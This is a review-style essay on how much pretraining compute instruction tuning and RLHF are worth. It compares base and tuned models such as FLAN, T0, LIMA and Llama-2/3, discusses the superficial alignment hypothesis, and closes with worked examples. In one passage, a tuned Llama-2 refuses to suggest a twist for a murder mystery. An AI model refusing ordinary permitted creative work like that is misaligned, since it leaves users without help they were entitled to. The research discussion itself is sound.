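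T0 did better than FLAN on two datasets, about as well on two and worse on two, although FLAN's base model had used at least ten times as much compute. Both models were tuned, so tuning alone cannot explain this. On unseen tasks, tuning helped a 3-billion-parameter T0 model but hurt an 8-billion-parameter FLAN model. Sanh and colleagues suggest that tuning's effect differed because their prompts were more varied and because T5 was pretrained by filling gaps, which they consider far more effective than next-token prediction. If they are right about the pretraining, it may also have helped T0 against GPT-3, and the factor of 9.5 would then overstate what tuning contributed.

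### Gains over the models' own base

Comparing a tuned model with its own base avoids this problem, since the architecture and pretraining data are the same. On RTE, without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 63.5%, FLAN's base model LaMDA-PT scored 73.3%, and FLAN scored 78.3% on average over its templates. LaMDA-PT therefore already had two thirds of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 before tuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN 80.2%, so tuning added nothing with a typical template. Yet BoolQ is one of six datasets that Wei and colleagues single out because FLAN beat GPT-3 by a large margin even when GPT-3 was given solved examples.

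On other datasets the improvement came from tuning. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the base model LaMDA-PT scored 41.8%, GPT-3 scored 57.6%, and FLAN, the tuned version of LaMDA-PT, scored 77.4%.

How large the gain looks also depends on whether the base model gets solved examples. Wei and colleagues tested translation between English and three other languages in both directions, scoring the output by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Averaging the six scores in their results gives the following:

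| Model | Average BLEU without examples | Average BLEU with examples |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT (base) | 10.0 | 31.7 |
| FLAN (tuned) | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-3 (base) | 22.0 | 33.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, tuning tripled the score. But LaMDA-PT with five examples did slightly better than FLAN with none, and when both models had examples, FLAN led by only 1.3 points. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, shows the same pattern. LaMDA-PT answered 18.4% of the questions without examples and 55.1% with ten, while FLAN answered 55.0% without any. For the same models and test, the compute-equivalent gain would be large if calculated from the zero-shot scores but small if calculated from the few-shot scores. The zero-shot scores probably also put LaMDA-PT at a disadvantage, because it was tested with prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3.

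Giving a base model solved examples, the usual way to improve its score, did not always close the gap. On the first part of ANLI, an inference dataset designed to be hard for language models, LaMDA-PT scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five. FLAN scored 47.7%, so tuning raised the score by about 8 points. Guessing gives 33.3%.

Averaged across the 11 datasets, the median score rose from 43% for the base model to 62% for T0, where random guessing would average 42%. But the base model was weak to begin with. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 6.2%, while a GPT-3 of similar size scored 72.5%. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen many of the test passages in training, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a model that is poor at continuing text has an unusual amount to gain from tuning on prompts.

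BigScience also tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, which allows a comparison of different sizes within one family. Its median scores average 52%, compared with 43% for the untuned model with 11 billion parameters. The smaller model was clearly better on five datasets, and both models were close to guessing on the other six. The T5 models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one, which is 3.7 times as large, also took 3.7 times as much compute to train.

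This is the one result from FLAN or T0 that fits the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, and it shows only that the gain was above 3.7 on those five datasets. T5 has no larger version that could raise this lower bound. A fitted curve would not help because the 11-billion-parameter base model still scored close to chance, leaving no slope to extrapolate. The smaller FLAN models show that the result can't be assumed to hold for other model families.

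The ratios are easier to compare side by side. The compute column leaves out tuning and T5's extra 100 billion tokens.

| Higher-scoring or comparable model | Opponent | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of pretraining compute | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 11 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | 9.5 | Tuning and model family |
| FLAN, 137 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 1.3 | 0.9 or 0.6 | Tuning and model family |
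| T0, 11 billion | FLAN, 137 billion | 12 | 11 or 17 | Model family and tuning data |
| T0, 3 billion | Untuned T5, 11 billion | 3.7 | 3.7 | Tuning and size |

### A thousand tasks and a thirtyfold saving

If performance on unseen tasks keeps rising with the number of tuning tasks, a developer could in principle add tasks instead of parameters. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ZeroPrompt* at Recurrent AI, a Chinese company that analyses sales conversations. They collected 80 public Chinese-language tasks and more than 1,000 from the company's own systems, such as judging whether a salesperson had promised a refund or whether a customer was asking about a medicine's effects. They tuned models of three sizes on up to 800 of the company's tasks and tested them on others. The scores below measure how well a model separates right from wrong answers, where guessing scores 50 and perfect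 separation scores 100.

| Model size | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

With 100 tasks, the largest model leads the smallest by 14 points, and with 800 tasks by only 2. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model with 0.4 billion parameters can do about as well as one with 12 billion, and that adding tasks therefore improves training efficiency "by 30 times in FLOPs" (floating-point operations). The 30 is the ratio of the models' sizes, 12 divided by 0.4. It is also the ratio of their training compute if both models saw the same number of tokens, which is a reasonable assumption within one model family.

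The experiment measures how far more tuning data can make up for a smaller model. Both models are tuned, so the figure of 30 is not a compute-equivalent gain from tuning. The strongest support for that figure is that the small model tuned on 800 tasks beat the large one tuned on 100, by 87.3 to 84.8. But the small model had also seen about eight times as many examples. When the large model was tuned on a similar number of examples, from only 80 tasks, it scored 88.7, higher than the small model.

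Xu and colleagues report that all three models ended with almost the same loss on the tuning tasks, while the small one remained clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. A few hundred classification tasks contain much less to learn than the internet does, so 0.4 billion parameters were enough. One can therefore conclude only that the small model caught up on this kind of work, since its general command of the language still lagged.

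Xu and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models in a separate test on 27 datasets. A tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 68.8, compared with 37.8 for its own base model and 40.7 for PanGu-α, an untuned Chinese model with 13 billion. The improvement was greatest on the company's own tasks, where the average over ten datasets rose from 51 to 89. On a public test of pronouns, a type of task absent from the tuning data, the score rose only from 44 to 48, while an untuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 58.

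Tuning on sales conversations did not steadily improve the average on public datasets either, so the researchers limit their conclusion to cases where the training and test tasks are similar. The thirtyfold saving was found for a company with hundreds of related tasks, and it is weak evidence of the saving for a general-purpose model.

### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

Google combined the FLAN and T0 approaches in Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which Chung and colleagues presented in 2022. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, Flan-T5 comes in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The developers tuned it on 1,836 tasks, including the FLAN and T0 collections. Some prompts contained solved examples and others did not, and some examples spelled out the reasoning before the answer.

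Comparing these models with GPT-3 again requires converting model size to training compute. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 starts from the pretrained T5, so a win over GPT-3 is again a win over a model that used about 9.5 times as much compute. Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, at three operations per parameter per token, comes to 9 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-3 used about 35 times as much compute as that, although it has 58 times as many parameters. A win by Flan-PaLM over GPT-3 would not show that instruction tuning can make up for less compute, because its base model, the largest PaLM, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3. The only informative comparison for Flan-PaLM is with PaLM itself.

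The appendix of *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives some scores for T5 with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt. At 11 billion parameters, T5 averages 31% on nine subjects and Flan-T5, the tuned version, averages 46%, while guessing would give 25%. Flan-T5 is ahead in seven of the nine subjects, level in one and behind in one. The individual scores are very noisy because some subjects have only about ten questions. At 80 million parameters, tuning brings no clear gain.

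The results are quite different when the models have to write out their reasoning first. The untuned T5 scored zero in eight of ten subjects, while Flan-T5 averaged 43%. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so the zeros mean that T5 failed to produce answers the graders could use, and are little evidence of what it knew. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from these scores would be very large, but most of it would come from learning the answer format.

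Later comparisons tend to be between tuned models. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), the tuning data behind Flan-T5 gave better results than the original FLAN data and an expanded version of T0's. Tuning on it also gave better results than OPT-IML-Max, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, on MMLU and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, both of which the developers had kept out of the tuning data. The result shows that one set of instructions can be worth much more than another, but not how much tuning is worth compared with no tuning, because OPT-IML-Max had also been instruction-tuned on a large collection of its own.

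### Whether more instruction data still helps

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, found only partial support for the belief, encouraged by the early papers, that more tasks and more examples would keep raising scores. They drew sets of instructions from a pool of 2 million and measured each set's coverage and depth. To measure coverage, they placed the instructions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and counted how many squares of a grid they occupied. To measure depth, they calculated how much a preliminary round of tuning improved the model's predictions on each example, adjusted this for response length, and multiplied it by the number of skills the example required.

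They then tuned Llama 3, a base model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 36 instruction sets of equal size. Coverage and depth together explained more than 70% of the variation in the tuned models' loss on other instructions from the same pool. Models tuned on sets covering more of the pool would be expected to do better on it, so results on outside benchmarks are more persuasive. On one benchmark of difficult requests, models tuned on the entire pool sometimes did worse than models tuned on a fraction of it.

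Wu and colleagues also used the two measures to choose examples. They divided the map into as many cells as they wanted examples and took the deepest one from each. On the MATH benchmark, they compared this with random selection from a pool of about 650,000 mathematics instructions:

| Examples used for tuning | Random selection | Selection by coverage and depth |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 62.2% |
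| 50,000 | 59.1% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 58.6% | 64.9% |

This supports the finding from FLAN, T0 and ZeroPrompt that variety matters, but undermines the idea that quantity alone does. Doubling the random set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples brought no improvement, while 20,000 chosen examples beat 100,000 random ones by 3.6 points. Every model in the table started from the same base, so they all had the same pretraining compute. Any compute-equivalent gain calculated from these scores would depend on which instructions the developers picked, and could be larger for a run with a fifth of the examples.

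## The view that tuning brings out abilities the base model already has

On this view, a model acquires its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and tuning only determines how it responds. A base model with a good prompt should then score about as well as the tuned model built from it. On translation and trivia, a few solved examples in the prompt brought FLAN's base model almost level with FLAN. If that held generally, the CEG would be close to 1, meaning that tuning would be worth hardly any pretraining.

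*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that neither reinforcement learning nor prompting can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied, so pretraining sets the ceiling on performance. Such a ceiling is compatible with any CEG, though. Suppose a base model has the abilities to score 80% on a test but scores only 30% with the best known prompt. Tuning that raises the score to 80% adds no new ability, but it may still be worth a hundredfold increase in compute. The CEG is near 1 only if prompting can also bring out the abilities that pretraining supplied, and most of the disputed evidence is about whether it can.

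### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the view its usual name, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost everything it knows and can do in pretraining, while tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. They used 1,000 to tune LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and they wrote most of the others themselves. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and training went through them 15 times. By the usual rule, that is 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a seventy-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

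Raters compared the result, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response to be at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model the researchers had tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

LIMA shows that tuning can take very little compute, but it gives no estimate of the CEG. Every model in the comparison was tuned, and the raters never saw responses from the untuned LLaMA with a good prompt, so the improvement from the thousand examples might have been small or enormous.

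### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned version of Meta's Llama-2 answer 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The rest were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

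These percentages somewhat overstate the similarity, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. Where the two disagreed, the tuned model's choice stayed in the text. A single different token at the start can determine whether a model answers the question or follows it with another question.

A better test is to let the base model write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues gave it a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers. OpenAI's models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 4.74 with the prompt, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. Only the 7-billion-parameter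 Llama-2 did worse with the prompt than with tuning.

Lin and colleagues did not calculate a CEG, but their scores are enough for a rough estimate. Meta trained both sizes of Llama-2 on the same amount of text, so the larger took about ten times the compute to train. A line through the two base models' scores, plotted against compute, then gives the CEG of the tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rating | Base, 7 and 70 billion, no examples | Base, 7 and 70 billion, URIAL prompt | Tuned, 7 billion | CEG over base without examples | CEG over base with URIAL |
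|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six qualities | 2.90 and 3.33 | 4.33 and 4.74 | 4.47 | 4,500 | 2.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 3.05 and 3.70 | 4.22 and 4.72 | 4.10 | 41 | 0.6 |

The estimate of 4,500 comes from extending a line far beyond the larger model, on a scale that stops at 5, so it is evidence only that the gain is well over 10. But a prompt of about 1,000 tokens lowers the estimate for the same tuned model to about 2, and to below 1 if only helpfulness counts.

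Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) also argued for this view in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on LIMA's responses with the instructions blanked out. An AI judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned model 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model's answers. The tuning data contained nothing about which response belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. The base model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did.

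Tuning on poems alone gave a win rate of 22.9%, even though the test requests were for things like recipes and biographies. Tuning on chess games gave no improvement. Hewitt and colleagues then replaced training with three handwritten rules that adjust the base model's next-token probabilities. The rules gradually increase the probability of ending the response, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 common words and symbols. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of the time.

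To test whether the results depended on base models having already seen instruction data in pretraining, the researchers repeated the experiments on OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included any. Training on responses alone worked just as well. Very simple changes therefore get a base model to answer, but the answers remain clearly worse. A win rate of 24.4% means that the judge preferred the tuned model about three times in four.

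### Prompted base models on a harder test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the URIAL prompt on more models and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The prompted base models mostly fell short:

| Model family | Base with URIAL, average | Tuned, average | Base with URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn |
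|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 4.83 | 6.53 | 5.75 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 7.11 | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.37 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 5.75 | 7.86 | 6.84 | 8.29 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 6.40 | 8.74 | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 7.96 | 8.96 |

The same calculation gives a CEG of 5.6 for the smaller Llama-2, whether one uses the average or only the first turn. The Llama-3 estimate doesn't require a curve, because the tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat the base model with 70 billion, which had a carefully written prompt and nearly nine times the training compute. The CEG relative to a prompted base model is therefore at least about 9.

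Some of this gap comes from the prompt. URIAL contains no example of a second turn, which explains part of the drop on that turn. Zhao and colleagues searched for three more examples that raised the score, and adding them took Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 6.95 to 7.81 on the first turn, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. This improvement is probably overstated, because they used MT-Bench scores to choose the examples. Simply adding more good examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

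They also gave both methods the same data, from three examples up to 4,000, in the prompt or as training material. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, but tuning was clearly better on the second. This suggests that much of the advantage of commercial tuning comes from the kind and amount of data developers use, which is far more than fits in a prompt.

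Sampling settings also affect how well a base model follows instructions. Without any examples, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn when it always picked the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on these settings, while the tuned version did about equally well with all of them. Part of a base model's apparent inability to follow instructions therefore comes from unlucky sampling of tokens, which tuning makes rarer.

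### Why exams and agent tasks give opposite answers

The best single piece of evidence for a CEG near 1 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. RLHF raised scores on some exams and lowered them on others, by up to about 13 points, but these changes nearly cancelled out.

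OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting answers would have favoured the model that could follow instructions. Leaving them out makes the comparison a fair test of knowledge, but it also removes the part of the exam where tuning was most likely to help.

GPT-4's results were very different on tasks that required it to act. In March 2024, safety evaluators connected several versions of it to the same simple program for running commands and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, cloning a small web game and answering questions that required research. The base model, with an example of the expected behaviour in its prompt, succeeded 5% of the time, and the tuned version of June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. The evaluators put the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as they got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in their most elaborate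 setup. Their work on better tools and prompts added another 8 points, which was within the margin of error.

The result doesn't give a compute multiple for tuning, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model and GPT-3.5 Turbo was itself tuned. The evaluators had also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought that more work would narrow the gap.

The two results can both be right, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row, including writing each command in a form the program can read. On a task with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes 67%. A gain in reliability too small to matter in a multiple-choice exam can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

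Tuning also improves mathematics but leaves exam knowledge unchanged. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the small open model OLMoE, reports that his team raised its average on a set of benchmarks from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct*, the documentation from Ai2, the institute that built the model, gives the averages as 38.4 and 45.6, but the twelve scores it lists average 39.8 and 49.8. All three pairs of figures compare two tuned versions of the model. Lambert also counts the last stretch of pretraining, on selected high-quality text, as part of post-training, so tuning in the narrow sense can't account for all of the improvement.

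The later version's training stages make a cleaner comparison because they share one base model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the model scored 55.7% after supervised training, 64.6% after training on preferences and 72.4% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On MMLU, the academic exam, it scored 55.3%, 54.9% and 55.1% after the same three stages.

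### Does tuning improve reasoning or only its format?

If tuning mainly taught style, performance should level off once the model had learned the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on increasing numbers of GSM8K training problems and sorting its mistakes into errors of format and errors of reasoning. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples.

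Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned the model on 1,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The version tuned on mathematics solved 46.5% of the test problems and the version tuned on LIMA solved 14.7%, although an AI judge usually preferred the LIMA version's answers. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis at best an over-simplification.

Their results rule out the idea that any thousand good examples are enough. They leave open whether the model learned to reason better or only to use abilities it already had, since the researchers did not compare the tuned models with a base model given solved problems in its prompt. Another of their results supports the older view. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. The base model scored 8% on the direct questions, while a version tuned to answer questions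 in several steps scored 32% before it was trained on the news. The tuning data contained nothing about these events, so the additional correct answers must have come from what was already in the base model or from better guessing.

Much of this dispute turns on what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain by retraining its output layer, and by that measure reasoning needs more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that retraining this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and propose to measure how much information the adaptation takes. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

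$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a set of changes to the weights, all compressed. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find.

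Some of the programs that adapt these models are short. Without adaptation, the pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. At this length, the best programs are mostly compressed prompts. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%.

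Smaller models needed much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its highest score, 67.6%. With the developers' tuned version, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and tuning makes it easy to reach.

Their results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, still count against a CEG of 1. The pretrained version scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K with any program they tried, up to several gigabytes in size, while the tuned version scored 82.8%. SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K training problems in the tuning data, which may account for part of the gap, and a better program for the pretrained version may exist. But the pretrained version had far more help than a prompt, including training of its own, and still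 scored 24 points lower.

The length of a program also does not measure the compute gain it provides, so a very short program can be worth a large multiple of training compute. The 545-byte program raised Olmo3-32B's score by at least 42 points, an improvement that might otherwise have taken a great deal of pretraining.

### Abilities that a base model has but does not use

Some of the clearest evidence that tuning can bring out a hidden ability comes from models' internal activity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six open base models and their tuned versions with those of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One task was to judge whether statements, some containing "not", were true. The probe could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect the difference until after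 tuning.

Tuning made the models worse, on average, at judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Their answers had been poor before tuning too, although the relevant information was again present in the models, and a probe could separate the two kinds of text well. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples, all news texts, to one model's tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but now tended to label human chat messages as AI-written. These findings fit the hypothesis in that the knowledge was already there, but they fit less well with the word "superficial", because the changes began in the early and middle layers of the networks and went well beyond the format of the answer.

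Outside a laboratory nobody sees the probe, only the answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before tuning, and that both can improve with training. They propose to tell them apart by how much information the model takes in as it learns:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{test}(\theta^*)\right]$$

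Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from it, and $L_{test}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit each, and ends up answering perfectly. It has absorbed about 10 bits if it learns the task after 10 examples, and about 500 if it keeps guessing for 500. A large improvement with a low total suggests that the model already had the ability. So far this is a theory with worked toy cases, and it gives no exact threshold for separating existing abilities from new ones, since a single example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty.

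### Whether bringing out an ability counts as a gain

Someone who holds the elicitation view can accept all the improvements above and still deny that they are worth any compute. They would argue that the larger base model in the comparison also has hidden abilities, and that leaving them hidden makes the smaller tuned model look better than it is. The reply is that users gain nothing from an ability they can't use. In Interconnects, Lambert takes a position between the two. He believes that tuning mostly extracts what is latent in the base model, but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because the gains in reasoning are large and depend on the right data.

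Bringing out a latent ability counts under the definition of the CEG, since only the scores matter. The definition leaves open how much help to give the base model, which depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to tune its model or train a bigger one should compare the tuned model with the base model given the best prompt the company would really use. The base model's unaided score is a poor guide to danger because, as Donoway and colleagues note, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability.

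Prompting has costs of its own, though compute is the least of them. LIMA's tuning covered 11.25 million tokens, at about $6N$ operations each, while reading the URIAL prompt means processing 1,011, at about $2N$ each. For models of equal size the ratio is

$$\frac{6N\times11{,}250{,}000}{2N\times1{,}011}\approx33{,}000$$

Tuning on LIMA's data thus takes as much compute as processing the prompt about 33,000 times, and a busy chatbot would soon pass that number. But the prompt is always the same, so a developer can process it once and store the result, which avoids most of the repeated compute.

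The labour is harder to avoid, because someone has to find a prompt that works for each kind of task. The evaluators who tested GPT-4 as an agent did not find one in two days. Tuning also takes labour, and it can make a model worse. Lin and colleagues found that the tuned Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while a prompted base model could be both careful and helpful. They still recommend tuning for programming, mathematics and agents.

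A stronger base model also does not reliably make tuning unnecessary. In the Llama-2 family, the tuned model's lead on MT-Bench shrank from 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 0.1 at 70 billion, as one would expect if large models respond better to prompts. But in the Llama-3 family, the lead was 2.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 at 70 billion.

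## The view that no single multiplier exists

The benefit of tuning almost disappeared as models grew in the Llama-2 family, but not in the Llama-3 family. Someone who thinks no single multiplier exists would expect this difference. On that view, one can calculate a CEG for particular models on a particular test, but CEGs for different models or tests do not estimate the same underlying quantity.

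To say that tuning is worth a factor of $k$ in compute is to make a claim about whole curves. Let $B_t(C)$ be the score of a base model with training compute $C$ on task $t$, and let $T_t(C)$ be its score after tuning. A single multiplier then requires

$$T_t(C)=B_t(kC)\quad\text{for every }C\text{ and every }t$$

If a single multiplier existed, tuning would shift the base model's curve left by the same distance on every task when scores are plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis. This requires three assumptions, each of which can fail with tuning. Base scores must rise with compute, or no larger base model will match the tuned one. The shift must also be the same at every scale and similar across tasks.

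### When base scores do not rise with compute

If extra pretraining does not change the score, the matching compute $C'$ does not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, treats the gain as undefined in such cases because the weaker method would need "infinite" compute. Davidson and colleagues abandon the measure for programs that let a model run code, browse the web or store notes, because a language model without such a program cannot do the tasks at all. They suggest comparing one agent design with another instead.

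A falling baseline is worse than a flat one, because the CEG then has a value, but a misleading one. Suppose base scores on a test fall from 40 to 30 as compute rises tenfold, and tuning lifts the larger model from 30 to 35. The base model that scores 35 has about a third of the larger model's compute, so the CEG is about 0.3, which counts as a loss even though tuning raised the score. InstructGPT's published results include both flat and falling baselines.

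### Whether RLHF is a gain in efficiency

Steven Byrnes's February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* states this view. It examines claims that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every six to eight months. Byrnes sorts improvements into five groups, the last of which contains changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". He puts RLHF in this group, along with long reasoning, tools and the handling of images and sound. He calls these changes important but gives no separate argument for putting RLHF among them.

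A reader objected that supervised tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable problems can all be quantified, because a much smaller model with these improvements can match a larger base model without them. The reader was effectively describing the CEG without using the term. Byrnes answered that he had not meant to belittle these changes, but was asking whether they could explain the published rates of progress. He believed the best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, was based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The reader agreed that only pretraining reduces perplexity, but thought anyone measuring progress now would have to use benchmarks.

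Much of the disagreement was therefore about which score to use. RLHF may be worth a lot of compute when measured by a benchmark, but its value is zero or negative when measured by perplexity, because it trains the model to do something other than predict ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues take a position close to Byrnes's, writing that methods such as instruction tuning "change model utility without improving pretraining efficiency". That is true, but it doesn't rule out measuring a CEG on a benchmark.

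However, one of the reader's examples counts against the CEG. The reader credited reinforcement learning with models' ability to do advanced mathematics and use tools, which had been "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If these abilities were out of reach for a base model of any size, the improvement is real but has no equivalent in pretraining compute.

### A worked case of a gain that depends on scale

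An invented example shows what happens when base scores do rise with compute but tuned scores rise faster. Measure compute in arbitrary units and let

$$B(C)=20+10\log_{10}C,\qquad T(C)=15+15\log_{10}C$$

At $C=1$, tuning lowers the score from 20 to 15. A base model could reach 15 with 0.32 units of compute, so the CEG is about 0.3. At $C=100$, tuning raises the score from 40 to 45. A base model would need $10^{2.5}$, or about 316, units to reach 45, so the CEG is about 3.2.

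The gain is smaller if one counts the compute that tuning saves in reaching the base model's score, a definition that Davidson and colleagues consider equally valid. The base model with 100 units scores 40, and a tuned model reaches 40 with 46 units, so the saving is a factor of 100/46, or 2.2. For these curves the general formulas are

$$\text{CEG}(C)=\sqrt{\frac{C}{10}},\qquad \text{saving}(C)=\left(\frac{C}{10}\right)^{1/3}$$

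| Compute | Base score | Tuned score | CEG | Compute saved at the base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 75 | 32 | 10 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest model would conclude that tuning is harmful. One who tested only the 100-unit model and assumed the CEG was constant would underestimate it tenfold at 10,000 units.

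Gundlach and colleagues also count compute saved, and they treat the gain as a function of compute. They define $f$ so that the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as the new method with compute $C/f(C)$, which makes $f(100)$ equal to 2.2 in the example. A single multiplier is the value of $f$ at one chosen amount of compute.

The researchers had a strong practical reason for using a function. Their experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high prediction error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of models from 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Other changes behaved much more like constant multipliers. When the researchers reversed four later refinements of the transformer together, the curve kept almost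 the same slope. Whether a gain depends on scale therefore has to be tested for each method. The researchers did not test tuning, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about it.

The extrapolated gain is also very sensitive to the difference in slope between the two designs. The researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 compute from all the changes they studied. If the difference in slope were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Ho still finds it plausible that gains depend on scale, and suggests that RLHF would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very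 important at the size of GPT-4. This is a judgement, but some experiments bear on it.

### How the benefit of tuning changes with model size

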